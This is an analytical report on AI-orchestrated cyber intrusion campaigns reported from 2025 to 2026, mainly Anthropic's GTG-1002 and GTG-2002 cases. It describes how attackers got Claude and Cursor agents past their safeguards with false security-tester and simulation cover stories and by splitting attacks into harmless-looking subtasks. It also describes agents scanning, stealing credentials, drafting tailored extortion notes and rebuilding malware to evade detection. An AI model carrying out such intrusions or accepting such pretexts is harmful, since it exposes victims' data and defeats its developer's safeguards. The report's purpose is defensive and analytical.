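# AI-orchestrated intrusion campaigns since 2025 and what they show about parallel operation

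## What is an AI-orchestrated intrusion campaign, and what does parallel operation mean?

An AI-orchestrated intrusion campaign is a set of attempts to break into computer networks in which AI agents do much of the work that skilled human attackers used to do, including choosing many of the steps. The attempts in a campaign share one actor, tools and aims, and the human who directs the agents is called the operator. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) is an early account, and describes a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic labels GTG-1002. Anthropic gives a GTG number to each group it has observed misusing its Claude models. AI developers, security firms and governments have since described further campaigns by state and criminal actors, many of which targeted several organisations in the same period.

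These campaigns attract attention mainly because of their potential scale. Skilled attackers are scarce, and each can work on only so many networks. If one operator can direct agents against dozens of organisations at once, this shortage limits attackers less. How much less depends on how closely the operator must supervise the agents, how often the agents are wrong, and how much the attackers gain from running them in parallel.

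### The stages of an intrusion

Security analysts usually describe intrusions using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. The catalogue groups methods by the attacker's immediate aim. Its full list of aims is long, but six stages are enough to follow the campaigns. The example used here is an invented insurance broker with sixty staff, whose office network has a public website, a mail system, staff laptops, a file server and a payroll database.

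1. The operator selects a target. This can be the broker by name, a category that includes the broker, or anyone who runs a product with a known weakness.
2. In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information for planning: which of the broker's systems face the internet, what software they run, who works there.
3. Initial access is the entry into the network, for instance with an employee's stolen password, a deceptive email or an unpatched flaw in the website.
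4. Lateral movement takes the attacker from the first compromised system to others in the same network, say from a receptionist's laptop to the file server and on to payroll. Attackers often need more passwords or higher privileges along the way.
5. Exfiltration is the copying of data out of the broker's systems.
6. The attacker then puts the data to use. A criminal group sells the client files, or threatens to publish them unless the broker pays. An intelligence service reads them and would rather the broker never noticed.

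Real intrusions often depart from this order, and ATT&CK doesn't prescribe one. O'Reilly's *The Adversary's Modus Operandi* explains that attackers change the sequence to suit the target and their own skills and resources. For example, a password from the broker's file server might give them access to a second office's network, where they would start reconnaissance again.

### Agents, frameworks and orchestrators

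A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model outputs a command, a program executes it and returns the result as text, and the model outputs the next command. In the broker's network, the first command might list the machines that respond, and the second might depend on which ones did.

The agent framework is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and divides up its tasks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) calls it "scaffolding". Memory matters because an intrusion can last for days, while a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time (its context window). One Chinese-speaking group described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so that each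 new session could continue the campaign.

Tools need a connection to the model, and developers once wrote a separate one for every data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered a common standard instead. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) compare it to a USB-C port, because any application that follows the standard can connect to any tool that does. The protocol is general-purpose, so an attacker's agent can run a network scanner through it just as an office assistant can read a calendar.

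An orchestrator is an agent or program that splits a job into tasks, and sub-agents are the agents that carry the tasks out. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the clearest description of this arrangement, using a legitimate product. A lead agent analyses a user's question, draws up a plan and creates several sub-agents, each with its own context window. The sub-agents search at the same time and return their findings, and the lead agent either combines them into an answer or starts another round. The lead agent has to give every sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear limits on its task, because sub-agents with vague instructions misread the task or repeated one another's searches. Running three to five sub-agents at once, each using several tools in parallel, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Multi-agent systems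 also used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) as an ordinary chat.

### Three roles for AI

The phrase "AI-enabled attack" covers three quite different arrangements.

In the first, the AI is an adviser. It answers questions and writes text or code, and a person does everything else. An attacker might ask it for a convincing email to the broker's staff, then send the email and wait for replies himself. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the same arrangement in office work, where a model without tools lists the steps and the user carries them out.

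An executor under step-by-step direction uses tools to act on the broker's systems, but the operator orders every step, such as listing the machines, trying a password on one of them, or opening a folder. The operator saves labour and needs less expertise. He still has to read each result before giving the next order, so he can attend to only a few networks at a time.

An orchestrator of whole stages receives an aim, such as finding a way into the broker's network, and the agents choose and carry out the steps until they achieve it or run out of options. The operator can keep approval gates, where the agents wait for his decision, for example before they move from reconnaissance to attack. A single agent that handles all of the reconnaissance also fills this role, even without sub-agents.

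An AI can have more than one role in a single campaign. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose operators made each targeting decision themselves, while scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens with no human involved. It therefore makes more sense to describe the AI's role at each stage than to give the whole campaign a single label.

In most recorded misuse, the model's role is closer to an adviser's than an orchestrator's. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used the models to develop capabilities, chiefly malware, and only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used them for lateral movement. Yet 80% of the actors had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic coding tool. Access to an agent is therefore poor evidence of orchestration, since many people who had one used it to write programs.

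In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described attackers' use of agents as early experimentation, not yet seen at scale and limited by unreliability and operational risk. A few weeks later, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) added that a human typically still directed the attacks. Most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September, however, involved direct execution or orchestration by AI, though the company chose them as its most notable cases and calls them untypical. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that Google's threat analysts have seen a similar shift, from isolated tasks towards agents that scan, respond to errors and continue with little human input.

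Existing catalogues do not help much in telling the roles apart. When Guru and colleagues mapped the banned accounts onto ATT&CK, GTG-1002's techniques were much like those of dozens of medium-risk actors. It differed in that its agents chained the techniques together, which ATT&CK had no entry for in June 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records a new edition of ATT&CK in October, whose additions include AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

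### What runs in parallel

Parallel operation means working on several targets, or on several tasks within one target, during the same period. The broker's network can illustrate all its forms.

Suppose first that the broker is one of twenty firms on the operator's list and the framework assigns an agent to each. This is parallel operation across targets. Each agent needs its own notes so that the broker's passwords aren't used in an attempt on a law firm on the same list.

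Now suppose the agents are inside the broker's network. One sub-agent searches the file server, a second tests stolen passwords against the mail system, and a third works out how the payroll database is organised. These are many tasks within one target, and an orchestrator collects the results.

Stages can also overlap. While one agent copies client files out of the head office, another is still doing reconnaissance on the broker's branch office, and a third sorts the copied files for anything that would raise a ransom. The Chinese-speaking group with the saved target lists worked like this on a larger scale. Anthropic found that it ran separate workstreams in parallel for intrusion, malware, data collection, reconnaissance of foreign governments and the search for new software flaws.

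These forms probably differ in difficulty. Anthropic's engineers found in 2025 that multi-agent systems did well when a question split into independent directions, and badly when all the agents had to share the same context or depended on one another's results. Attacks on twenty unrelated firms are about as independent as tasks can be. Tasks inside one network are less independent, because the sub-agent at the mail system needs the passwords that the sub-agent at the file server has just found. It is not yet clear whether the finding carries over from research to intrusion, or from the models of 2025 to later ones. If it does, attackers should find it easier to add targets than to add agents within a target.

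### What is new about it

Criminals have long used scripts that scan the internet for a known weakness and exploit it on thousands of machines without a person watching. A script does the same thing everywhere, so if a server has an unusual configuration, the script fails and either moves on or records the failure for a human to follow up. Mass attacks therefore targeted weaknesses that many victims shared, while tailoring an attack to one victim took an expert's time.

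The newer claim is that judgment about each different target can also run in parallel. Judgment here means choosing the next step based on what a particular network returned. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) made the economic argument before most of the campaigns came to light. Generic ransomware encrypts everything and demands payment. Attackers could instead use a language model to read what is on each machine and tailor the demand to it, threatening a broker over its clients' medical claims and a law firm over its case files. To gain entry, they could look for thousands of easy flaws in products with a few thousand users each, instead of one flaw in a product with millions. Carlini and colleagues showed that such attacks were practical with the models of the time, but acknowledged that some still cost too much for wide use.

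The argument depends on cost, which had already fallen far for some tasks. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) puts the cost of exploiting a published weakness with GPT-4, by then an old model, at a few dollars per attempt, and notes that attackers can run many such attempts in parallel.

Evidence of parallel operation has to show agents doing different things at different targets. A long list of victims is not enough, because a script can produce one too. Some cases fall between scripted and parallel operation. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking criminal actor found one way in that worked and repeated it against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with slight changes for each. That is more than a script would do, but most of the judgment went into the first success.

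### From targeted to gained

Reports of these campaigns give numbers of organisations, and the numbers count different things. Suppose the operator who attacked the broker extends his list to 200 firms. His campaign might look like this:

| Count | What it includes | Invented campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Organisations that the actor scanned, attacked or listed for attack, whether or not the attack worked | 200 |
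| Attempted | Organisations that the actor tried to enter | 70 |
| Compromised | Organisations where, according to the reporting body, the actor gained unauthorised access | 9 |
| Data taken | Organisations whose data the actor copied out | 5 |
| Money or intelligence gained | Organisations that paid, or whose data brought the actor money or useful information | 1 |

It is fair to say that this campaign attacked 200 organisations, but it compromised only nine, so "compromised 200 organisations" would overstate the result more than twentyfold. The list of 200 targets also provides almost no evidence about how agents operate in parallel, because a script could have scanned them all in an afternoon. Agents may have had to adapt to one network after another in the seventy attempts and nine compromises.

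Real campaigns also breach far fewer targets than they attempt. GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 entities, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist had 42 tracked targets and breached at least 14 of them, by Anthropic's count. AI agents sometimes report false findings, such as a password that doesn't work or a successful entry that never happened, so an attacker's own log can overstate the number of compromises.

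The amount an attacker demands also doesn't show how much it received. For example, the actor who later attacked the thirty AI companies had earlier taken about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

The counts also do not always shrink from one row to the next. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into only one organisation, a software provider, but extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

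## What did the two campaigns reported in 2025 show?

In August 2025 Anthropic described a lone criminal, GTG-2002, who stole organisations' data and demanded money to keep it private. In November it described an espionage group, GTG-1002. Both used Claude Code. Nearly all the public evidence about them comes from Anthropic, which could see how the attackers used its model but little of what they did elsewhere.

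### GTG-2002: one criminal and at least 17 organisations

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Some of the stolen files came from a defence contractor and a financial institution.

The criminal seems to have taken whatever targets turned up. Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to reach an office network from outside, and sorted the possible ways in by country and technology. A script could have done the same, so the agent probably mattered more after the scan, when each network was different.

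The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions, which gave Claude Code the same context in every session. The file contained preferred attack methods, rules for ranking targets, and a cover story that the criminal was a security tester with official contracts. Inside a network, Claude Code looked for the most important servers, collected passwords, and helped the criminal gain higher privileges and move between machines. It also disguised the criminal's tools as ordinary software, and tried other disguises when the first ones failed. It then copied out data and organised it for blackmail or sale. The stolen data included social security numbers, bank details, patient records and export-controlled defence documents.

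The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it. Claude analysed each victim's finances to suggest a ransom, then wrote a note citing the victim's exact financial figures, its number of employees and the regulations it might have broken. The notes, which appeared as the victims' machines started up, set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours with rising penalties. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and were occasionally higher. Claude also drew up "profit plans" with fallback options, such as selling the data to other criminals or blackmailing individuals named in it. This is close to the tailored extortion that Carlini and colleagues had proposed as an economic possibility.

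Anthropic's descriptions of the human role are hard to reconcile. In August, it wrote that the criminal had let Claude make tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take and how to word the demands. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. But in November, to show how much further GTG-1002 had gone, Anthropic wrote that humans in the earlier campaign "remained very much in the loop directing operations".

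Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude ran the commands and made many small choices while the criminal decided what to do next. This fits Anthropic's August report, which lists the AI's role in the intrusions as direct operational support with real-time guidance, suggesting that a person was there to receive the guidance. On this reading, Claude mostly carried out close directions during the break-ins and had more freedom when it analysed the data and wrote the demands.

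There is also little evidence about whether the intrusions ran in parallel. Seventeen organisations in a month is roughly one every two days, so a single operator with a fast assistant could have attacked them one after another. Anthropic mentions simultaneous data extraction from several victims but gives no timeline. In a sample session summary, the operator wants Claude to finish with the current victim before moving on to the next. This suggests sequential work, but Anthropic labels the summary as simulated, so it is weak evidence.

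The outcome is also uncertain. Anthropic's full report describes the campaign as "potentially affecting" at least 17 organisations, its shorter summary says the criminal targeted them, and The Japan Times reported that the scheme had "impacted" them. The criminal did steal data from several, but Anthropic did not publish exactly how many were compromised or report whether anyone paid. It banned the accounts, began to build an automated screening tool for such activity, and shared technical indicators with authorities and partners.

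### GTG-1002: about 30 targets and a handful of intrusions

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December that this was within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

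The group's roughly 30 targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a handful of intrusions, and VentureBeat puts the number at four. Some early coverage confused targets with compromises. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by claiming that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

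The group had built an agent framework around Claude Code and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. Claude acted as orchestrator, and its sub-agents, also instances of Claude, each received a small technical task such as a scan, a password test or a database query. Anthropic's account is unclear about how much of the orchestration Claude did and how much ordinary software did. In one passage, Anthropic writes that the framework's "orchestration logic" tracked progress, moved the operation from phase to phase and collected results. If a fixed program did those things, Claude mainly decided what to do within each phase.

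Splitting up the work also hid its purpose, because each task looked harmless on its own. Graham testified that the group used many accounts and had separate instances of the model work on parts of the attacks on different targets. It is therefore hard to say whether the group divided the work to go faster or to avoid detection, and it may well have wanted both.

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

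1. **Target selection.** The operators entered the targets. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was taking part in defensive tests.
2. **Reconnaissance.** Claude examined several targets at the same time and kept a separate context for each. In one of the successful intrusions it mapped the internal network and picked out valuable systems such as databases. Across other targets it catalogued hundreds of services.
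3. **Finding weaknesses.** Claude looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested whether the code worked. It then reported to the operators and waited at an approval gate before full exploitation.
4. **Credentials and lateral movement.** Claude collected passwords and certificates, worked out which systems each one opened, and mapped the network from the inside. The operators reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems.
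5. **Data collection.** Here the agents had the most freedom. At one technology company Claude searched databases, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. The operators approved the final selection.
6. **Documentation and handover.** Throughout the campaign, Claude kept structured notes on services, credentials, stolen data and progress, so that a different operator could take over or an interrupted attack could resume.

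Some of the approval gates came late. Claude asked for permission to exploit the target's systems only after it had tested its exploits on them. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, the agent downloads the results before the operator approves what to exfiltrate. The last gate may therefore have controlled which data the group kept more than which data its agents accessed. The operators spent minutes at the gates reviewing work that had taken the agents hours.

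Anthropic also found evidence suggesting that the group passed its lasting access to other teams once the first intrusions had met their intelligence goals. These teams might have stayed in the networks for months, with or without AI. Anthropic's figures don't include their work or the value of anything they found.

Little of the attack technology was new. The agents mostly used open-source security tools, including network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases. The group's own development work was in connecting these tools to Claude, with separate servers for running remote commands, controlling a browser, analysing code and confirming that an exploit had worked. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation and took intensive human work. Once it was built, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

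GTG-1002 is much better evidence of parallel operation than GTG-2002. Anthropic states that reconnaissance in GTG-1002 ran against several targets at once, with separate contexts. The evidence is thinner for the later phases because only a handful of intrusions succeeded, which limits how many networks the agents could have moved through in parallel. Anthropic refers to multiple simultaneous intrusions but doesn't say how many were under way at any one time.

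### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

The most widely repeated number from the campaign is the share of the work that AI did, which Anthropic has described in several ways. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that AI executed about 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work" independently, and put human engagement at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In the accompanying post, it wrote that AI performed 80 to 90 percent "of the campaign". Graham told Congress that Claude had automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks, and that humans reviewed its output and directed it in the rest.

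The first and last of these are the most defensible because they cover only carrying out the attack. "The campaign" is broader, since it would naturally include building the framework, which Klein described as human work, and choosing the targets.

Anthropic inferred AI's share of the work from the tempo of the activity, the volume of requests and patterns in the accounts' behaviour. It hasn't published what it counted as a unit of work, which greatly affects the result. If agents in the insurance broker's network run 900 commands while the operator makes 100 decisions, AI does 90 percent of the work. If the agents then scan ten times as thoroughly and run 9,000 commands, their share rises to about 99 percent, although the operator still makes 100 decisions. Counting hours, or weighting each decision by its importance, would give different results.

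The figure doesn't measure success either, since an agent can do 90 percent of the work and still fail against 26 of 30 targets. It also leaves out what the operators did away from Claude, such as checking a password by hand or reading stolen files, because Anthropic could see only the use of its own model. The omitted work may be substantial, since the operators had to check for false findings.

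Anthropic also estimated that the group used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. Graham called this estimate preliminary and cited the 80 to 90 percent figure to illustrate it, so the two numbers shouldn't be treated as independent evidence. "One operator" is probably not a literal count either, because Anthropic's report refers to multiple operators and handovers between them.

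A third number is easier to interpret but still ambiguous: Anthropic said humans intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Elsewhere it uses "campaign" for the attack on a single target. If it does so here, taking thirty targets through every phase would have required 120 to 180 human decisions. The real total would be lower, because most attempts failed and many presumably ended before the later decision points.

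### The corrected request rate

In its full report, Anthropic argued that the speed of the attack proved the model was acting autonomously, since no person working interactively with an assistant could keep up that pace.

The post that accompanied the report originally gave a rate of thousands of requests per second. On 14 November, the day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests at the peak, "often multiple per second", which is about a thousandth of the original rate. The corrected rate agrees with the full report, which gives multiple operations per second but still calls the request rates "physically impossible".

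The argument still holds after the correction, but it is weaker. Nobody can type several considered requests every second for long, so software must have sent many of them. This shows automation, but not whether a model or a fixed program chose the next step, since a script can send requests much faster. The rate is also modest for a parallel operation. Three requests a second, spread over thirty agents, would be one request per agent every ten seconds, which is ordinary for a coding agent that runs commands and reads the results.

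Anthropic's second argument was that Claude took in far more data than it put out as text, which suggests that it was processing stolen files rather than writing explanations for people to read. This is useful evidence about the data collection phase, but a person could also load large files into a model and ask for a short summary. The most direct evidence would be the session logs, with the agents' choices and the operators' replies in order, but Anthropic has not published them.

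### The dispute over the report

Within a day, security researchers objected to the report's lack of technical detail. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said it had no indicators of compromise, the digital traces (such as internet addresses and file fingerprints) that defenders use to look for an attacker in their own networks. The Stack reports that a specialist who goes by djnn complained that the report did not identify the tools or explain how a response team could recognise an AI agent in its network. The Stack contrasted it with a report the security firm Volexity published in October, which covered a suspected Chinese group that used language models and did include indicators.

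Klein responded in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it had agreements with. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Private sharing may have helped those organisations, but it left everyone else unable to check the account. Anthropic has since become more open. In September 2026 it published malware names and a section of indicators for a Russian espionage group, though these don't make the 2025 campaign any easier to verify.

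Anthropic did not name the targets either, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Victims often have good reasons to stay anonymous, but without names outsiders can't compare Anthropic's account with what the victims found in their own systems.

Other critics doubted that the campaign was new. Beaumont noted that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, from heise online, quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, who doubted that the attackers could get results from AI models that nobody else could. Anthropic had conceded much of Beaumont's point in its original report, writing that the group relied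 overwhelmingly on standard tools. Graham confirmed in December that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic considered the campaign new because agents combined those tools with little supervision.

Later evidence gives that claim some support. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the same operating model had spread to every class of actor it investigated, and that publicly available frameworks reproduced much of it. If the report is right, Tentler's doubt now looks mistaken, though the evidence again comes from Anthropic.

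The disagreement about autonomy was partly about wording. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram at which a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to work. Klein agreed that a human operator was still necessary and said this was why Anthropic hadn't called the attack fully automatic. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made a more useful criticism. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack, but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, where the model had hallucinated or how often humans had to step in. Graham addressed these questions only in general terms when he testified a month later. He said that most attempts failed, the model hallucinated frequently and humans had to approve the main transitions, but he gave no rates.

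Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence" but did not explain why in the November report. Klein and Graham later said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state actors, that its targets matched known Chinese intelligence interests, and that its operators kept Chinese office hours, with lunch breaks and public holidays. Klein said there was further evidence that he couldn't disclose. Office hours are weak evidence on their own, because other people work in the same time zone and an attacker can imitate a schedule. The overlap in infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't examine it.

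Several observers wondered why a Chinese state group would use an American model whose developer could watch the group's activity. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that the group wanted to be seen, to send a message to Washington. Graham said the group probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. His explanation fits better with the group's efforts to hide, which included a network of accounts and concealed routes to them.

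The Chinese government rejected the accusation. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said on 14 November that he was not familiar with Anthropic's report, according to The Star. He criticised accusations made without evidence and said China opposed hacking. In September 2026 Anthropic attributed the campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group. It gave no reason for the softer wording, which may not reflect a change in its assessment.

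Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned Anthropic's motives. He told a US senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him, and The Stack quotes him accusing Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic did draw policy conclusions from the campaign. In his testimony, Graham called for government testing of models, more sharing of threat intelligence and restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Meta also had an interest, as a developer of openly available models, but neither company's interest shows whether Anthropic's account is true.

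### The two campaigns compared

| | GTG-2002 | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One criminal | A group that Anthropic calls Chinese state-sponsored |
| Targets | At least 17 organisations in about a month, largely opportunistic | About 30 organisations, chosen by the operators |
| Human role | Wrote standing instructions and, by Anthropic's later account, directed the intrusions | Built the framework, chose targets, reviewed findings and gave approval at a few gates |
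| Evidence of parallel operation | Mass scanning, but no timeline of the intrusions | Reconnaissance of several targets at once, with separate contexts |
| Outcome | Data stolen from several organisations; ransom demands of $75,000 to over $500,000; payments unknown | A handful of intrusions; data stolen and access apparently passed to other teams; intelligence value unknown |

The operators of GTG-1002 appear to have given each target less attention than the criminal did, and they had more targets. The cases can't show whether this lowered their success rate. GTG-2002 went after organisations that its scans had marked as vulnerable, whereas GTG-1002 chose its targets for their intelligence value, and they were probably better defended. The 17 organisations also include only those potentially affected, and there is no figure for how many others the criminal tried and abandoned.

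## Who attacked many targets with AI agents between December 2025 and September 2026?

A wider range of organizations reported on the campaigns of the next ten months than on the two earlier ones in 2025, partly because attackers were careless with their own servers. Amazon found an attacker's server that was open to anyone on the internet, and Gambit Security, a start-up in Tel Aviv, reconstructed three campaigns from material that attackers had left behind. Google learned of another campaign through Mandiant, its incident-response business, and Anthropic published a new set of cases in September 2026.

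Eight of these campaigns had many targets and a known role for AI. The table shows what each headline number counts:

| Campaign | Period | Reported number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government | Late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 | 9 | Agencies breached |
| FortiGate | 11 January to 18 February 2026 | Over 600 | Devices compromised |
| GTG-10007 | Within December 2025 to August 2026 | About 50 | Organisations targeted |
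| GTG-20006 | Within December 2025 to August 2026 | More than 20 | Organisations targeted |
| GTG-50029 | Spring 2026 | 42, of which at least 14 | Organisations targeted, then compromised |
| Aur0ra | 8 April to 26 May 2026 | 10, of which at least 7 | Networks where the gang used an agent, then confirmed breaches |
| Six-hour theft | Second quarter of 2026 | Thousands | Credentials stolen |
| Online retailers | From July 2026 | At least 27 | Companies compromised in six days of September |

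One organisation can own dozens of firewalls and hundreds of credentials, so the two largest numbers do not reliably show how many organisations the attackers reached.

### Over 600 firewalls, with software that AI wrote

A Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). FortiGates are Fortinet firewalls that many organisations also use to let staff connect from home.

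The actor's software searched the internet for devices with exposed management pages, then tried commonly reused passwords, so the actor didn't need a flaw in the product. This worked where the owner had chosen a weak password and required no second login step. Each device's configuration file contained the passwords of remote users and administrators and a map of the network behind the device. The actor used these files to enter internal networks and, in the compromises that AWS confirmed, copied the complete database of account credentials. The actor also targeted backup servers, which AWS regards as possible preparation for ransomware.

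The actor used at least two commercial AI services to help with nearly everything except the break-ins themselves. The main one drew up attack plans with step-by-step instructions, expected success rates and time estimates. It also wrote most of the software, including tools that coordinated the scans, sorted the stolen configurations, extracted passwords, connected to victims' networks and mapped them. The actor turned to the second service when stuck inside a particular network. The actor once submitted the full internal layout of an active victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach the remaining systems.

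In AWS's account, however, the human ran the tools, so the AI served as an adviser and programmer. The part of the campaign that ran in parallel, the scanning and password testing, was ordinary automation. The actor also made few judgments about individual targets, tending to drop any network that didn't match the plan and try an easier one. The campaign is good evidence that AI lets a weak programmer build the tools for a mass attack, but poor evidence that agents can work through hundreds of different networks.

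AWS found clusters among the 600 devices that seemed to belong to one large organisation or to one company managing networks for others, so the number of organisations affected is lower than 600. The actor entered the internal networks of even fewer. AWS says only that there were "multiple".

### Agents under close direction

In two of the Gambit cases an agent did act inside victims' networks, with a person giving frequent instructions.

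The earlier campaign began in late December 2025, when an attacker or small group broke into Mexican government systems. The breach hit nine agencies, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* (2026), which dates Gambit's full report to April. Claude Code generated and executed about 75% of the remote commands, according to TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in a significant evolution in offensive capability* (2026). A program of more than 17,000 lines sent data from 305 internal servers to an OpenAI model, which turned it into 2,597 structured reports.

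Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports more than 1,000 prompts and more than 5,000 commands, or about five commands per prompt. The attack covered nine agencies, so the average was over 100 prompts per agency, which suggests that the operator was closely involved. The attackers took 195 million identity and tax records, 15.5 million vehicle registrations and millions of property records. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the identity and tax records presumably include duplicates, companies or people who have died.

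Gambit's August 2026 report covers Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that had accidentally exposed a server. The server held 28 chat sessions between one or more of the hackers and the agent in Cursor, a coding assistant owned by SpaceX. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the hackers told it that the attacks were a simulation. Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI* identified six of the victims from the logs, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German garage-door manufacturer and a Scottish body that inspects helicopter landing sites.

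The gang usually broke into the victim's network itself before using the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026) explains that the hackers gave the agent credentials or an existing connection to the victim, then had it explore the network, check what a stolen account could do and try to gain higher privileges. Sometimes they gave it only an objective, and at other times they named a tool or told it to follow a plan it had written earlier. Most commands failed on the first attempt.

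Accounts of this case differ on the number of victims. OODA Loop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks* (2026) reports that the gang used the agent in ten networks and that Reuters counted at least seven confirmed breaches. Gambit also linked a second set of eight victims to an Aur0ra operator, with medium confidence. Both sets include organisations in Germany and Argentina, so they may overlap, and adding them together could count some victims twice.

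One person attacking the victims in turn could easily have run all twenty-eight sessions for ten victims over about seven weeks, so the known facts can be explained without parallel operation. It is also unclear what the gang gained. One victim, a title insurer in Louisiana, appeared on the gang's leak site, which usually means the victim refused to pay. Reuters could not establish how much the agent contributed to the break-ins, or whether every breach led to theft and extortion.

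### Two espionage groups

GTG-10007 is a Chinese-speaking group that kept its target lists and stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic believes the group's operators probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province, and identified two of them as undergraduates in computing. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including schools, shops, energy companies, hospitals, banks and government agencies.

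Its operators routinely had a lead agent split up reconnaissance or work inside a compromised network and send the pieces to many sub-agents at once. Reconnaissance also ran as a continuous loop in which agents scanned a category of targets, compared what they found with known weaknesses and saved the results to a shared memory, which supplied new targets for the next round. In another workstream, agents searched security products for zero-days, flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. They guessed where a flaw might be, wrote code to exploit it, tested the code on a lab copy and revised it until it worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, but the group confirmed only some of its discoveries.

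Another thirteen agents ran on a schedule without supervision. They downloaded material from websites and social media, including public US military contract notices, and a separate program summarised and scored it in the style of an intelligence report. They are a good example of unattended parallel work, but most of what they collected was public, so they shouldn't count as thirteen agents breaking into networks.

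The operators spent most of their time building the workflows and reading their output. They stepped in directly when an automated attack, a weak password or an exposed control panel let them into a network. Even then, the agent listed the machines, gathered credentials and moved from one host to the next. Anthropic says this hands-on work was "exclusively" against victims in China, although the agents also scanned governments and diplomatic bodies abroad.

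Few thefts are known for an operation with fifty targets. The group took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education-technology company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also entered a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them. The theft in Southeast Asia is hard to reconcile with the claim that hands-on work took place "exclusively" in China. That claim may be too strong, or perhaps the agents took the records without an operator's direct involvement, which would make this one of the more autonomous intrusions on record.

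GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, mainly automated the upkeep of its tools and its access. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Spies have long built custom malware, used it until security products learned to recognise it, and then paid programmers to build more. GTG-20006 gave this job to agents:

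1. Monitoring agents checked whether security products had begun to detect any of the group's malware.
2. If so, other agents modified and rebuilt it.
3. The agents repeated this until the products no longer detected it.
4. The new version went to temporary servers, ready for use against victims.

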